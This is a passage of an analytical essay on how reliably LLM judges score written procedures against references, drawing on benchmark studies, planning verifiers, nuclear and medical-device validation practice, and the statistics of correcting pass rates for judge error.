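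The 94.5% stability figure also doesn't measure resistance to added length, which matters for procedures. The researchers had planned two types of edit that make a sentence longer without changing its claim, but they dropped both because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the claim had stayed the same.

Two other parts of the study are unfinished. The abstract claims that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but Chen and colleagues later state that they did not measure this. They also did not run a planned check on whether combining several judges makes verdicts more stable without making them more responsive. Developers therefore cannot learn from this study whether a panel of judges would fix the problem.

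### How much surface features reveal about human labels

The labels may partly explain why judges agree with people as often as they do, despite missing so many changes. Chen and colleagues built simple programs that could use only the surface of a text, such as its length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. They had these programs predict which response in a pair was marked as better, using pairs from public collections that researchers use to test judges. Guessing would be right half the time.

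The programs were right on 67.4% of pairs in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. They were right on 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and on 54.7% in RM-Bench, where the style of the responses was deliberately varied. A fifth collection, HelpSteer2, has separate ratings instead of pairs. RewardBench was designed to remove the advantage of long answers, and as a result a program that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs.

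A judge that agrees with 67% of the votes in MT-Bench may not have understood any of the responses, but one that agrees with 85% must be using something these programs could not. The human votes may still be right, because a better answer sometimes needs more words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

But they go too far in concluding that high agreement is evidence only of stability. In How2Everything, the human majority passed about 51% of the 200 plans, so a judge that passed every plan would agree with it that often. GPT-5 agreed on 83%, so it clearly responds to some difference between sound and flawed plans, though we don't know which one. If the flawed plans came mostly from weaker models, they may also have been shorter or clumsier. Scoring the same 200 plans by length alone would show how much of the increase from 51% to 83% requires reading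 the steps.

### Reliability statistics that describe the test set

Some researchers try to avoid human labels by using statistics from educational testing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these statistics can describe the answers in a test while appearing to describe the judge.

He wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Because he chose which claims to include in each answer, he knew every correct verdict. He often replaced an omitted claim with a sentence about something closely related. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims were present, and 180 of the answers received usable verdicts.

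The first statistic, KR-20, measures how strongly the items on a checklist tend to go together. In its standardized form, it depends only on the number of items K and the average correlation r between them:

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K\,r}{1+(K-1)\,r}=\frac{10\times 0.098}{1+9\times 0.098}\approx 0.52$$

The judge's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore get almost the same KR-20, so 0.52 does not measure this judge's reliability. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the differences grew. If all the answers are about equally good, the items correlate weakly and KR-20 is low, however accurate the judge is.

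The other two statistics are the dependability index, which measures how far scores lie from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether an answer would still pass with a different sample of checklist items. Neither measures how often a judge's decision to pass or fail an answer is correct, although both seem to. With pass marks of four to seven claims, the judge's decisions were correct for 90.0% to 96.1% of answers. Even for a judge without errors, the dependability index was only 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85.

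Comparing the judge's decisions with the correct labels was much more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so almost all its errors were false acceptances. These rates come from one judge and artificial answers, so they may not hold elsewhere. But this kind of error is relevant to procedures, because a plan may contain a plausible step in place of the one it needs.

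How2Everything and StepBench compare their judges with human labels, so they avoid the mistake that Zhu describes. But the people who gave those labels read the same reference as the judge, which remains a problem.

### Judges that agree with one another

A small study of legal reasoning gives some reason to doubt that agreement among several judges is independent confirmation. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three different prompts. One prompt gave little guidance, one included an expert's description of the four steps of legal analysis, and one included steps that the model had derived from the court's official guide.

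Three senior law students compared the model's assessments with the court's own and rated how comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5. Three language models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did the same. The models agreed with one another much more (Krippendorff's alpha 0.41) than the students did (0.09), but each model's ratings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' ratings follow a pattern the models share rather than human judgment.

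The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and their alpha is low mainly because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale. When human ratings barely distinguish one assessment from another, no judge can correlate strongly with them. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The judges' advantage in consistency also disappears for conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11.

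Both groups also ranked the three prompts in the same order, with the expert's description first and the minimal prompt last. This supports the view that averages can be right even when individual scores are unreliable.

The study is still a reason for caution about How2Everything, where four judges ranked the models in the same order. Language models learn from similar text and may share preferences, so the judges' agreement doesn't show that their scores reflect whether a procedure works.

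### Errors planted in research reports

A more direct way to find out what a judge misses is to add a known error. Wang, He and colleagues did this in *Time to REFLECT* (2026) with research agents, programs that search for information in several steps and write a report. They used a language model to insert one error into a copy of the agent's work, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the error was in the copy and not in the original. A judge succeeded on a pair if it scored the original higher than the copy.

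The researchers tested 14 judges on 472 pairs. The best results were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools such as web search, and 47.5% for errors in the final report. Equal scores counted as failures, so a result below 50% means that the judge often scored the damaged version at least as high as the original, but not that it did worse than guessing.

The detection rate varied widely by type of error. GPT-5.4 detected only 37.0% of the errors in grounding tool use in the evidence, compared with 90.9% of the structural errors in tool use, though there were only 11 structural errors. An average over both types would hide the low rate for grounding errors, which matters more to someone relying on the report.

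Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. On reasoning errors, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. But some problems, such as a report that drifts from the question, were easier to detect in the full text.

How2Everything and StepBench have the judge read the whole plan at once. Reading everything at once is probably less of a problem for a plan of ten short sentences than for a long record of an agent's work, so judges may detect more errors in procedures than they did here. A researcher could easily run the same kind of test by deleting the cornstarch from a reference, giving the damaged version to the judge as a candidate, and checking whether the judge fails it. People would still have to confirm that each deletion ruins the procedure, as they did in both experiments.

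### Longer plans pass more often

For procedures, length is the surface feature with the clearest effect on scores. In early experiments, Chang and colleagues found that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score, even though they had tried not to add information. In response, they gave every model the same three examples and asked it to write each step as one concise sentence with one main action. This brought the models' procedures much closer in length to the references.

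Longer plans were still more likely to pass. In an analysis of seven models, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.015. Ten extra points therefore multiply the odds by about 1.16, so a plan with a 50% chance of passing would then have a chance of about 54%.

An effect of this size can't explain the gap between GPT-5, which passes on 68.0% of the procedures, and a small model, which passes on 6%. It could matter at the top of the ranking, where GPT-5 leads Claude 4.5 Opus by 3.7 points. If the same association applied to these two models and had nothing to do with quality, a difference in length of about 11 points would produce that lead.

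However, some of the association probably reflects quality. One plan for making glazed nuts in a slow cooker failed because it left out the cooking times, the heat settings and whether the lid should be on. A longer plan that included them would deserve to pass. The analysis of seven models can't separate such useful detail from padding.

The rewriting experiment comes closer to separating them because it was meant to keep the substance the same, but that is hard to do. When Chen and colleagues had a model lengthen sentences, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim about the evidence. In about two-thirds of the first batch of 46 sentence pairs, most annotators saw a change in what the sentence claimed. A convincing test of length bias in procedures would need people to check every rewritten plan for new information before counting how many verdicts change.

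The bias is more serious when developers train a model on the judge's score, because the model can learn to write longer plans instead of better ones.

### Errors in the reference

A judge can also depend too much on the reference. How2Everything tells the judge that the reference is guaranteed to work, StepBench tells it that the reference is reliable, and both discourage the use of outside knowledge. The judge can therefore pass a plan that repeats an error in the reference and fail one that corrects it, because the correction contradicts a step in the reference.

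How often this happens depends on the quality of the references, and evidence of their quality is limited. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of the references in How2Everything's test set. For StepBench, Rahmani and colleagues asked three people to assess each of 200 procedures that GPT-4.1 had edited. At least two of the three judged 81.5% of the procedures correct, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the same share applied to the whole benchmark, about 1,270 of its 6,885 references would have some fault.

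These percentages come from different procedures and different questions, so their difference doesn't measure how lenient GPT-4.1 is. But in StepBench, people rejected 37 of 200 procedures that GPT-4.1 had edited and kept. This is a good reason to be careful with the 96.6%, because GPT-4.1 had also prepared the procedures it checked there. Some of the 37 may have been sound on wikiHow before the editing damaged them, but that makes no difference when scoring a plan, since the judge is given only the edited version.

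All of these checks consist of reading. Only 59 of the 2,920 source articles for StepBench carry wikiHow's "Tested" tag.

For some goals in How2Everything, a guarantee of success has no clear meaning. One reference explains how to interpret an astrological birth chart. The larger collection from which Chang and colleagues drew the test set includes 117 procedures from the website Spells of Magic. A judge can check whether a plan contains the same steps as a spell, but it would be strange to call a pass evidence that the spell works.

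### The head-lice treatment

How2Everything's prompt includes a head-lice example in which repeated shampooing counts as a critical failure. This example shows the same problem in a case where the outcome matters. The prompt presents the reference as certain to work, which gives the judge no reason to check whether the treatment kills lice.

There are four possible situations:

| | The treatment kills lice | The treatment does not kill lice |
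|---|---|---|
| The plan follows the reference | Pass, and the plan works | Pass, but the lice survive |
| The plan repeats the shampooing | Fail, although the plan probably works | Fail, but because of the extra wash |

The judge reaches the right verdict for the right reason only in the top left cell. In the bottom right cell, it correctly fails a useless plan, but its explanation would mislead the reader. A reader who then removed the extra wash would get a passing verdict but still have lice.

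The reference could also be incomplete. Suppose the product needs a second application a week later and the web page doesn't mention it. A plan that adds the second application would be better than the reference, but the judge might fail it for repeating a step.

As with an outdated waiting period in the apartment sale, agreement with annotators who use the same reference would not reveal any of this.

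### What the reference contributes

A good reply to this criticism is that Chang and colleagues use the reference to make the question more definite and do not claim that it is perfect. Without it, the question would often be unclear. For example, the goal of selling a share of an apartment does not specify a country, so one judge might apply French law and another Russian law, and both could defend their verdicts. A reference with a 30-day wait gives every judge and annotator the same requirement to look for. Asking the judge to rely on its own knowledge instead would replace a web page's errors with a language model's, which are harder to inspect.

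This argument is convincing as a reason to give the judge a reference, but less so as a reason to tell the judge that the reference is guaranteed to work. Researchers could keep the reference as a guide to the intended method, but also ask the judge to flag any step that seems dangerous or ineffective, and then send those cases to a person. Verdicts would be less consistent, since judges would disagree about which steps to flag.

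Errors in the references can distort a ranking even though every model faces the same references, because the errors may not affect the models equally. A better-informed model is more likely to correct a mistake, and the judge may then mark it wrong. Suppose that 4% of the 7,000 references, or 280, contain an error. One model corrects the error in three-quarters of these cases and another in one-quarter, and both otherwise repeat it. If the judge fails every correction and passes every repetition, the better-informed model loses two percentage points relative to the other, which is more than half of GPT-5's lead over Claude 4.5 Opus.

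The reply therefore shows that a reference makes verdicts easier to compare. But checking a plan against a reference only tests whether the plan keeps what is essential in one written version. This is nearly the same as testing whether the plan works when the reference is a well-tried recipe, but the two results can differ when the reference is a head-lice treatment from an unchecked web page.

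## The view that a procedure must be carried out or reviewed by an expert

A procedure is correct if a person who follows it reaches the goal safely, and reading the text doesn't show whether that happens. Someone who reads the head-lice treatment can predict whether it will kill the lice, but has to use it to find out. If this is right, a judge's pass is a prediction based on other text. Agreement with human annotators adds little evidence that the procedure works, because they make their predictions from the same text.

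An expert reviewer and an LLM judge both read the text, but there is more reason to trust the expert, who has seen the results of similar procedures. A school nurse has seen lice treatments work and fail, and a plumber knows which repairs leak. A language model's training text also contains many reports of results, which makes this difference smaller, but the judge's prompt in How2Everything discourages the use of that knowledge.

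### The argument from automated planning

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model may propose plans, or sequences of actions, but a sound external checker should accept or reject them. A checker is sound if every plan it accepts satisfies its own rules.

Planning takes knowledge of what each available action requires and changes, and the ability to combine actions so that they don't interfere with one another. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that language models are a rich source of this knowledge, but don't trust them to combine the actions. They think people miss this weakness when looking at plans nobody intends to carry out, such as sample wedding plans. A plan like this can list all the right tasks and still have the caterer arrive before the hall opens.

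In one experiment, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 block-stacking puzzles when the prompt included a worked example, but only 4.3% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program. In another experiment, GPT-4 had to color points so that no two connected points had the same color. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Having it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognize correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones.

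These figures are out of date, and results from 2024 are not a sound basis for judging what current models can do. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a follow-up from the same year, already found that OpenAI's o1 planned better than earlier models, although o1 was unreliable on harder problems and usually produced a plan even when no solution existed.

The argument about guarantees has held up better than the figures. Kambhampati and colleagues connected a language model to VAL, a program that checks formal plans, and sent the errors VAL found back to the model for up to 15 rounds. The share of stacking puzzles solved rose to 82%. When the names in the puzzles were disguised, the share reached only about 10%, but every plan the system returned had passed VAL. A weak model with a sound checker often returns no plan, which is much safer than returning a bad one.

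### A three-step plan for a kitchen faucet

A checker like VAL keeps track of the state, the list of facts that are true at each moment. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). For example, an invented plan for replacing a faucet starts with the water on, the old faucet in place and the new one at hand.

| Step | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
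|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the shut-off valve | Water is on | Water is off | Water is on |
| 2. Remove the old faucet | Water is off; old faucet is in place | Sink hole is free | Old faucet is in place |
| 3. Fit the new faucet | Sink hole is free; new faucet is at hand | New faucet is in place | Sink hole is free |

The checker goes through the steps in order. If the preconditions of step *i* are all in the current state, it updates the state:

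$$s_i=\left(s_{i-1}\setminus \text{del}(a_i)\right)\cup \text{add}(a_i),\qquad\text{provided that } \text{pre}(a_i)\subseteq s_{i-1}$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, pre is the action's set of preconditions, and add and del are the facts the action makes true and false. The plan passes if each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains the goal.

If the goal is only to have the new faucet in place, this plan passes. Without step 1, the checker stops at the step that removes the old faucet, because the water is still on. If the goal also requires running water, the full plan fails, because no step reopens the valve. A human reader might easily overlook the missing step, since most people would turn the water back on without being told.

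But the checker's only information about valves is what is in the table. Suppose the valve is old and no longer closes fully. In the table, closing it always turns the water off, so the checker passes the plan, and the kitchen floods when someone follows it. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe a plan that passes VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model". The model is the description of actions and their effects, and it can be wrong, just as a reference procedure can give a 30-day waiting period where the law requires 60.

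A formal model still has an advantage over a reference procedure, because experts can correct it once and then use it to check thousands of plans. Kambhampati and colleagues propose having a language model draft the formal model and experts revise it once for each field. This could work for plumbing, but the 14 topics in How2Everything would need a very large number of formal models, and some goals, like interpreting a birth chart, have no agreed effects to describe.

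Kambhampati and colleagues also recognize that a full guarantee is often unattainable. They write that in NASA mission planning, human and automated reviewers can at best give a "no objection" certificate, each from their own point of view. They would let language models review a plan's style or its fit with a user's preferences, but not its correctness. How2Everything and StepBench have their judges assess correctness, which this framework reserves for a sound checker. I think a judge's pass is another "no objection", from a reviewer whose error rate has been measured only against other readers' judgments.

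### Verification and validation of emergency procedures

Safety-critical industries verify instructions by checking whether the text is technically right, and validate them by checking whether the intended users can carry them out. Validation in this sense is different from the validity of a score. The instruction "Close the shut-off valve" could pass verification but fail validation with a beginner who can't find the valve.

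The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects experts both to review and to try out the procedures that operators follow in an accident. Its review plan, *Operating and Emergency Operating Procedures* (2007), requires a plant's program to give adequate assurance that procedures are technically correct and usable. The procedures must also match the control room and equipment, and suit the number, training and experience of the staff. A reader who has only the text and a reference can assess the technical content, but not whether the text gives the right locations for the controls or whether the shift has enough people.

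A 1981 NRC checklist for evaluating emergency procedures describes two methods. In a desk-top review, the evaluator reads the procedure alongside related documents. In a walk-through, operators go through the steps without operating the plant. A simulator adds the instrument readings and time pressure of an accident. The NMP-1 nuclear plant had separate documents for the two kinds of check. OEI's verification document provides checklists and forms for recording discrepancies, while its validation document provides simulator scenarios, exercises and questionnaires for operators to complete afterwards.

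A procedure's usefulness depends heavily on the user's situation. For example, the NRC requires emergency guidelines to let operators keep the plant safe without first diagnosing what has gone wrong. This requirement comes from the action plan that followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Suppose a plant has an accurate procedure for each type of accident, but operators must identify the accident before they can choose a procedure. A judge could pass every procedure separately, and the set could still be useless in the first minutes of an emergency, before operators know what has gone wrong.

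### Testing instructions on the people who will use them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing medical devices by having ordinary users perform the tasks. The fullest account is in the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2026 with new definitions but did not change what it expects from the tests, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

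The tests concentrate on critical tasks, which the 2016 text defines as those that would or could cause serious harm if the user did them wrong or left them out. In How2Everything, a critical failure is one that prevents the goal. Leaving out the cornstarch is a critical failure, but it harms nobody. A judge that looks mainly for obstacles to the goal might pass a plan for unblocking a drain that clears the drain but burns the person who follows it.

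The manufacturer recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. It normally excludes its own employees because they know the product too well. Test conditions have to be realistic, with dim light or distractions if users would face them. Participants who receive training wait at least an hour before the test to allow for forgetting. They can consult the instructions during the test without being told to do so.

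Observers then record errors and close calls, in which a participant makes a dangerous mistake but corrects it in time. Interviews come afterwards and can't replace observation, because some people make several errors without noticing and have no complaints. The human labels behind both benchmarks are also opinions that no one checked against observation.

If a test reveals a serious problem and the manufacturer rewords the instructions to fix it, the FDA does not accept the new wording without further test data showing that it reduces the risk. In a benchmark, the judge would just score the revised text again. The FDA also ranks written warnings and training below changes to the device itself, because users may forget them or not have them to hand, which makes even excellent instructions a fairly weak form of protection.

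### What an expert adds

An expert can notice things that are missing from both the plan and the reference. For example, a plumber might add a step to the faucet plan to open the old faucet and check that the water has stopped. Plumbers may do this so routinely that they never write it down. The FDA recommends that manufacturers look for similar knowledge in complaint files, in databases of reported problems and among the staff who train customers. A lay reader with one web page has neither the plumber's experience nor these other sources.

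Experts also know local conditions. In an example from the NRC, operators can throttle emergency cooling water at some plants but only switch it on or off at others. An instruction to reduce the flow that is correct at the first kind of plant can't be followed at the second. The NRC therefore requires a technical justification when a plant's equipment differs from what the general guidelines assume and the difference affects safety.

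Finally, an expert can judge how serious an error is, which a binary verdict doesn't record. The FDA lists seven tasks for using a blood glucose meter, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. A clinician knows that a patient who misreads the number may take the wrong dose of insulin, but a lay reader may think interpreting the result is as minor a step as waiting for it.

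Expert review still does not test whether users can follow the procedure. According to the FDA, its success depends partly on how well the expert can predict what users will do, and many errors are found only by watching users. Experience can even make gaps harder to notice. A plumber who has found thousands of shut-off valves may not notice that the instructions omit where to look.

### Objections to relying on trials and experts

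The obvious objection is that requiring a trial or expert review for every procedure would take too much work, and in practice would leave most everyday procedures unchecked. Having 15 people try each of the 7,000 plans that one model writes for How2Everything would take 105,000 trials, and the next model's plans would need a new set. Even wikiHow has tested only 2% of the articles behind StepBench.

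Some trials are also too dangerous to run. Nobody can damage a reactor to test the emergency procedure, and the FDA allows manufacturers to study some hazards on paper for the same reason. A simulator helps, but it relies on its designers' model of how the plant behaves, so a success there also shows only that the procedure works under that model.

A test covers only the people and conditions in it. Suppose one user in ten would make a certain dangerous mistake. If the participants are typical and independent, the chance that none of 15 makes it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. For a mistake that one user in a hundred would make, the chance is 86%. A test in which none of 15 people makes a dangerous mistake is therefore good evidence against common errors but very weak evidence against rare ones. The FDA tells manufacturers to deliberately include rare but hazardous situations in tests, but manufacturers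 can include only the situations they think of.

People may also succeed in a trial with little help from the text. Participants in an FDA test can ignore the instructions, and some will succeed because they have used a similar device before. This is sensible for testing whether the device is safe. To test whether a written procedure works, researchers would need participants who depend on it, and would ideally compare them with people who are given only the goal.

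Experts can miss problems and disagree with each other. The FDA describes expert review as relying heavily on personal experience and opinion. It also notes that several reviewers are likely to find more problems than one, so a single reviewer probably misses some. The NRC admits that it has no strict criteria for parts of its review, so its staff must use professional judgment. Two lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether "the statutory waiting period" is clear enough for someone selling an apartment. An expert's opinion is better evidence than a lay reader's on technical points, but it isn't a perfect standard for counting an LLM judge's errors.

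### Matching the check to the harm

People who hold this view can answer most of these objections by reserving trials and experts for procedures that could do serious harm and accepting a judge's verdict on the rest. A lawyer should read the plan for the apartment sale, because wrongly approving it could lead to a lawsuit, while wrongly approving the cake-flour plan would only ruin a cake.

Regulators already work roughly like this. The FDA's 2016 guidance gives more weight to the severity of a user's error than to its probability, because the probability is very hard to estimate. In May 2026, the FDA added a risk-based framework for deciding how much evidence a manufacturer must submit (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* that some modified devices need only a short summary, and devices without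 critical tasks need an explanation of why there are none. Only the third category requires a full report with user testing. The decision also depends on how complex the device is to use, its history of use and how well existing safeguards work, according to *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

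Chang and colleagues apply a similar idea to How2Everything. They warn that instructions about health, law and chemicals can be sensitive, and they planned to remove procedures for regulated or high-risk activities before releasing their data. Removing these makes the data safer to publish, but it also makes a high score on the remaining procedures weaker evidence about the procedures where errors matter most.

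I find the reply convincing in principle, but someone has to sort the procedures by harm before choosing a check, and that person usually has only the text. The FDA warns that watching users can reveal critical tasks that the analysis on paper missed. A faucet plan can look harmless, for example, even though a failed valve could flood the apartment below. If a language model does the sorting and classifies a dangerous procedure as harmless, that procedure will get only the cheapest check. Developers can reduce this risk by sending doubtful cases to experts, but this costs more.

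Language models create a further difficulty because they can write a new procedure for every request. A manufacturer tests one set of instructions and prints it for every customer, but a chatbot's plan for treating head lice may change from one request to the next. Under the FDA's rule about changed wording, a changed plan would need a new test. The NRC faced a milder version of this problem with revisions to emergency procedures. It decided that a sound, well-documented process for producing them matters more than a one-time review, which gives no assurance about later versions.

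A developer could take the same approach by having nurses review a sample of a model's head-lice plans before each release and testing the riskiest steps with parents. This would give much better evidence about the model than a judge's pass rate alone. But nurses would not review the new plans that the chatbot writes for parents after release.

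## What a judge's errors do to the score

Trials and expert reviews cost too much for most procedures, so developers will keep comparing models by their judge scores. Defenders of this practice argue that a judge's errors cancel out in a comparison because the same judge scores every model. Whether the errors cancel depends on two error rates, which can be calculated for both benchmarks from their published figures.

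### From error rates to a pass rate

Let p be the true rate, meaning the share of a model's plans that the human majority would call sound. The judge has a false-alarm rate a (the share of sound plans that it fails) and a false-pass rate f (the share of flawed plans that it passes). Its passes therefore consist of the sound plans it recognizes and the flawed plans it misses:

$$\text{Observed pass rate}=p(1-a)+(1-p)f=f+(1-a-f)\,p$$

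How2Everything (Chang et al.) reports that its distilled judge, How2Judge, agreed with the human majority on 81.4% of the sound plans and 79.6% of the flawed ones. The judge therefore failed 18.6% of sound plans (a) and passed 20.4% of flawed ones (f). If p is the fraction of plans that are sound, the observed pass rate is 0.204 + 0.61p.

With these rates, a model that never writes a sound plan still scores 20.4%, and a perfect model scores only 81.4%. True rates from 0 to 100% are compressed into a range of 61 points, so a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as 6.1 points. The factor 1 − a − f is called Youden's J, a standard measure of diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to soundness.

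If a and f are the same for every model, the defenders are right about rankings, because a higher true rate always gives a higher score. But the gaps between models' scores are smaller than the gaps between their true rates, and the chance that a passing plan is correct depends on which model wrote it.

| True rate | Observed pass rate | Flawed plans among those the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.3% | 2.7% |
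| 50% | 50.9% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 32.6% | 50.1% |

A passing plan from the strongest of these models has about a 1 in 37 chance of being flawed. For the weakest model, the chance is 1 in 2, although the judge is equally accurate in both cases. The weakest model writes so many flawed plans that the fifth the judge wrongly passes equals the number of sound plans that pass.

### What 200 labeled plans can establish

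Readers can also calculate Cohen's kappa from the published percentages, though Chang and colleagues do not report it for their judge. Counts of 102 sound and 98 flawed plans reproduce those percentages for both How2Judge and GPT-5.

| | Sound by the majority label | Flawed by the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| How2Judge passes | 83 | 20 |
| How2Judge fails | 19 | 78 |

How2Judge passes 51.5% of the plans and the majority passes 51%, so chance agreement is 0.515 × 0.51 + 0.485 × 0.49, or 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.805, so kappa is (0.805 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.61. The same calculation for StepEval, the distilled judge in StepBench, gives a kappa of about 0.65.

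Kappa and J are almost equal here because about half of the plans are sound. If 90% were sound and How2Judge kept the same error rates, J would still be 0.61, but kappa would fall to about 0.37. A kappa from a balanced sample therefore overstates how well the judge can tell sound plans from unsound ones when a very good model wrote them.

All of these figures come from a sample of only 200 plans, so the 80.5% agreement has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. The two error rates have wider margins, about eight points each, because each depends on only about 100 plans. The false-pass rate could be anywhere from 12% to 28%. J could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.72, so a true 10-point difference might appear as 5 to 7 points.

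### Working back to the true rate

Solving the equation for p gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{\text{observed pass rate}-f}{1-a-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and compares it with newer methods.

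GPT-5's pass rate of 67.99% becomes (0.6799 − 0.204) / 0.61, or about 78%. Claude 4.5 Opus rises from 64.3% to about 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.1% to about 59%. The order stays the same, but GPT-5's lead over Claude grows from 3.7 to 6.1 points.

The corrected figures are much less precise than the raw ones. GPT-5's raw score has a margin of error of only about one point from the choice of 7,000 tasks. After the correction, the margin is about 10 points in either direction, so GPT-5's true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 88%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so judging another 7,000 plans would hardly reduce it.

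Labeling more sound plans than flawed ones slightly narrows the margin for a model like GPT-5. Because such a model writes mostly sound plans, the judge's false-alarm rate affects the model's estimate far more than the false-pass rate does. With 155 sound and 45 flawed plans in the labeled set, instead of roughly equal numbers, GPT-5's margin would shrink from about 10 points to 9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for choosing this split.

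The corrected estimate can also have a larger average error than the raw one, as Greiner showed in a 2003 result cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). The formula divides by J, so errors in the inputs grow when J is small. How2Judge's J of 0.61 multiplies them by about 1.6, and a J of 0.1 would multiply them by 10.

### Scores that constant error rates cannot produce

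The formula assumes that a and f are the same for plans from any source, but the benchmarks' own results contradict this. The weakest snapshot in How2Everything, an early version of the one-billion-parameter Olmo 2, has a pass rate of 0.06%, or about four plans in 7,000. If the judge passed 20.4% of flawed plans here too, it would have passed at least 1,400. The correction therefore gives this snapshot an impossible true rate of −33%.

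Chang and colleagues scored 50 Olmo snapshots, and 33 of them fall below the supposed minimum of 20.4%. Sampling error in f can't explain scores near zero.

This is probably because some flawed plans are easier to recognize than others. Almost 60% of the weakest snapshot's outputs had the wrong number of steps, and over a third repeated a step word for word. Any judge would mark most of these as failures. A flawed plan by GPT-5 is more likely to resemble Gemini's apartment sale plan, which had every step in order but was missing one wait.

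Rahmani and colleagues report that StepEval agrees with the majority on 84.8% of sound plans and 80.2% of flawed ones. A model's observed pass rate on StepBench should therefore lie between 19.8%, if all its plans are flawed, and 84.8%, if all are sound. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 92.1% and Qwen3 4B scores 11.2%. Correcting these scores for the judge's errors gives impossible true pass rates of 111% and −13%.

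These two cases are weaker evidence than the Olmo snapshots. The 84.8% comes from about 99 sound plans and has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the real maximum could be close to 92%. Even then, every plan by GPT-5.6 Sol would have to be sound. More plausibly, the judge's error rates differ for this model's plans.

A judge's errors can make a model's score too low or too high. If all of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans are sound and the judge wrongly fails 8% of them, the score is 92%. If a fifth of its plans are flawed, and the judge passes 95% of the sound plans and 80% of the flawed ones, the score is also 92%. The score understates the share of sound plans by 8 percentage points in the first case and overstates it by 12 in the second. Only labels on this model's own plans could distinguish the two cases.

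### How unequal error rates distort a ranking

A small difference in the judge's error rates can produce the whole gap between two leading models. Suppose that 75% of each model's plans are sound, for both GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and that the judge passes 20.4% of each model's flawed plans. If it wrongly fails 16% of GPT-5's sound plans and 21% of Claude's, the scores are 68.1% and 64.4%, almost exactly the published ones.

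There is no evidence that this happened, but the validation sample is far too small to rule it out. To measure the difference between two models' false-alarm rates to within five points, researchers would need about 465 sound plans from each. If three-quarters of the plans are sound, they would have to label about 1,240 in total, which would cost about $22,000 at the $18 per procedure that Chang and colleagues paid.

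Unequal error rates could also inflate apparent progress during training. If a model's share of sound plans stayed at 20% while its flawed plans became more fluent, raising the judge's false-pass rate from 5% to 20%, its score would climb from 20% to 32%. An effect of this size couldn't explain the largest Olmo 3 model's whole rise from 6% to 43%, but it is bigger than most of the changes between successive snapshots. Labels on an early and a late snapshot would show how much of the rise is real.

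Fiedler found a comparison in which unequal error rates reversed the result. He had two larger models judge whether answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were correct. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge with known answers, so he could check every verdict. In biology, Gemma outperformed Qwen by 4.8 percentage points. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing.

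| Estimate from Mistral Large's verdicts | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

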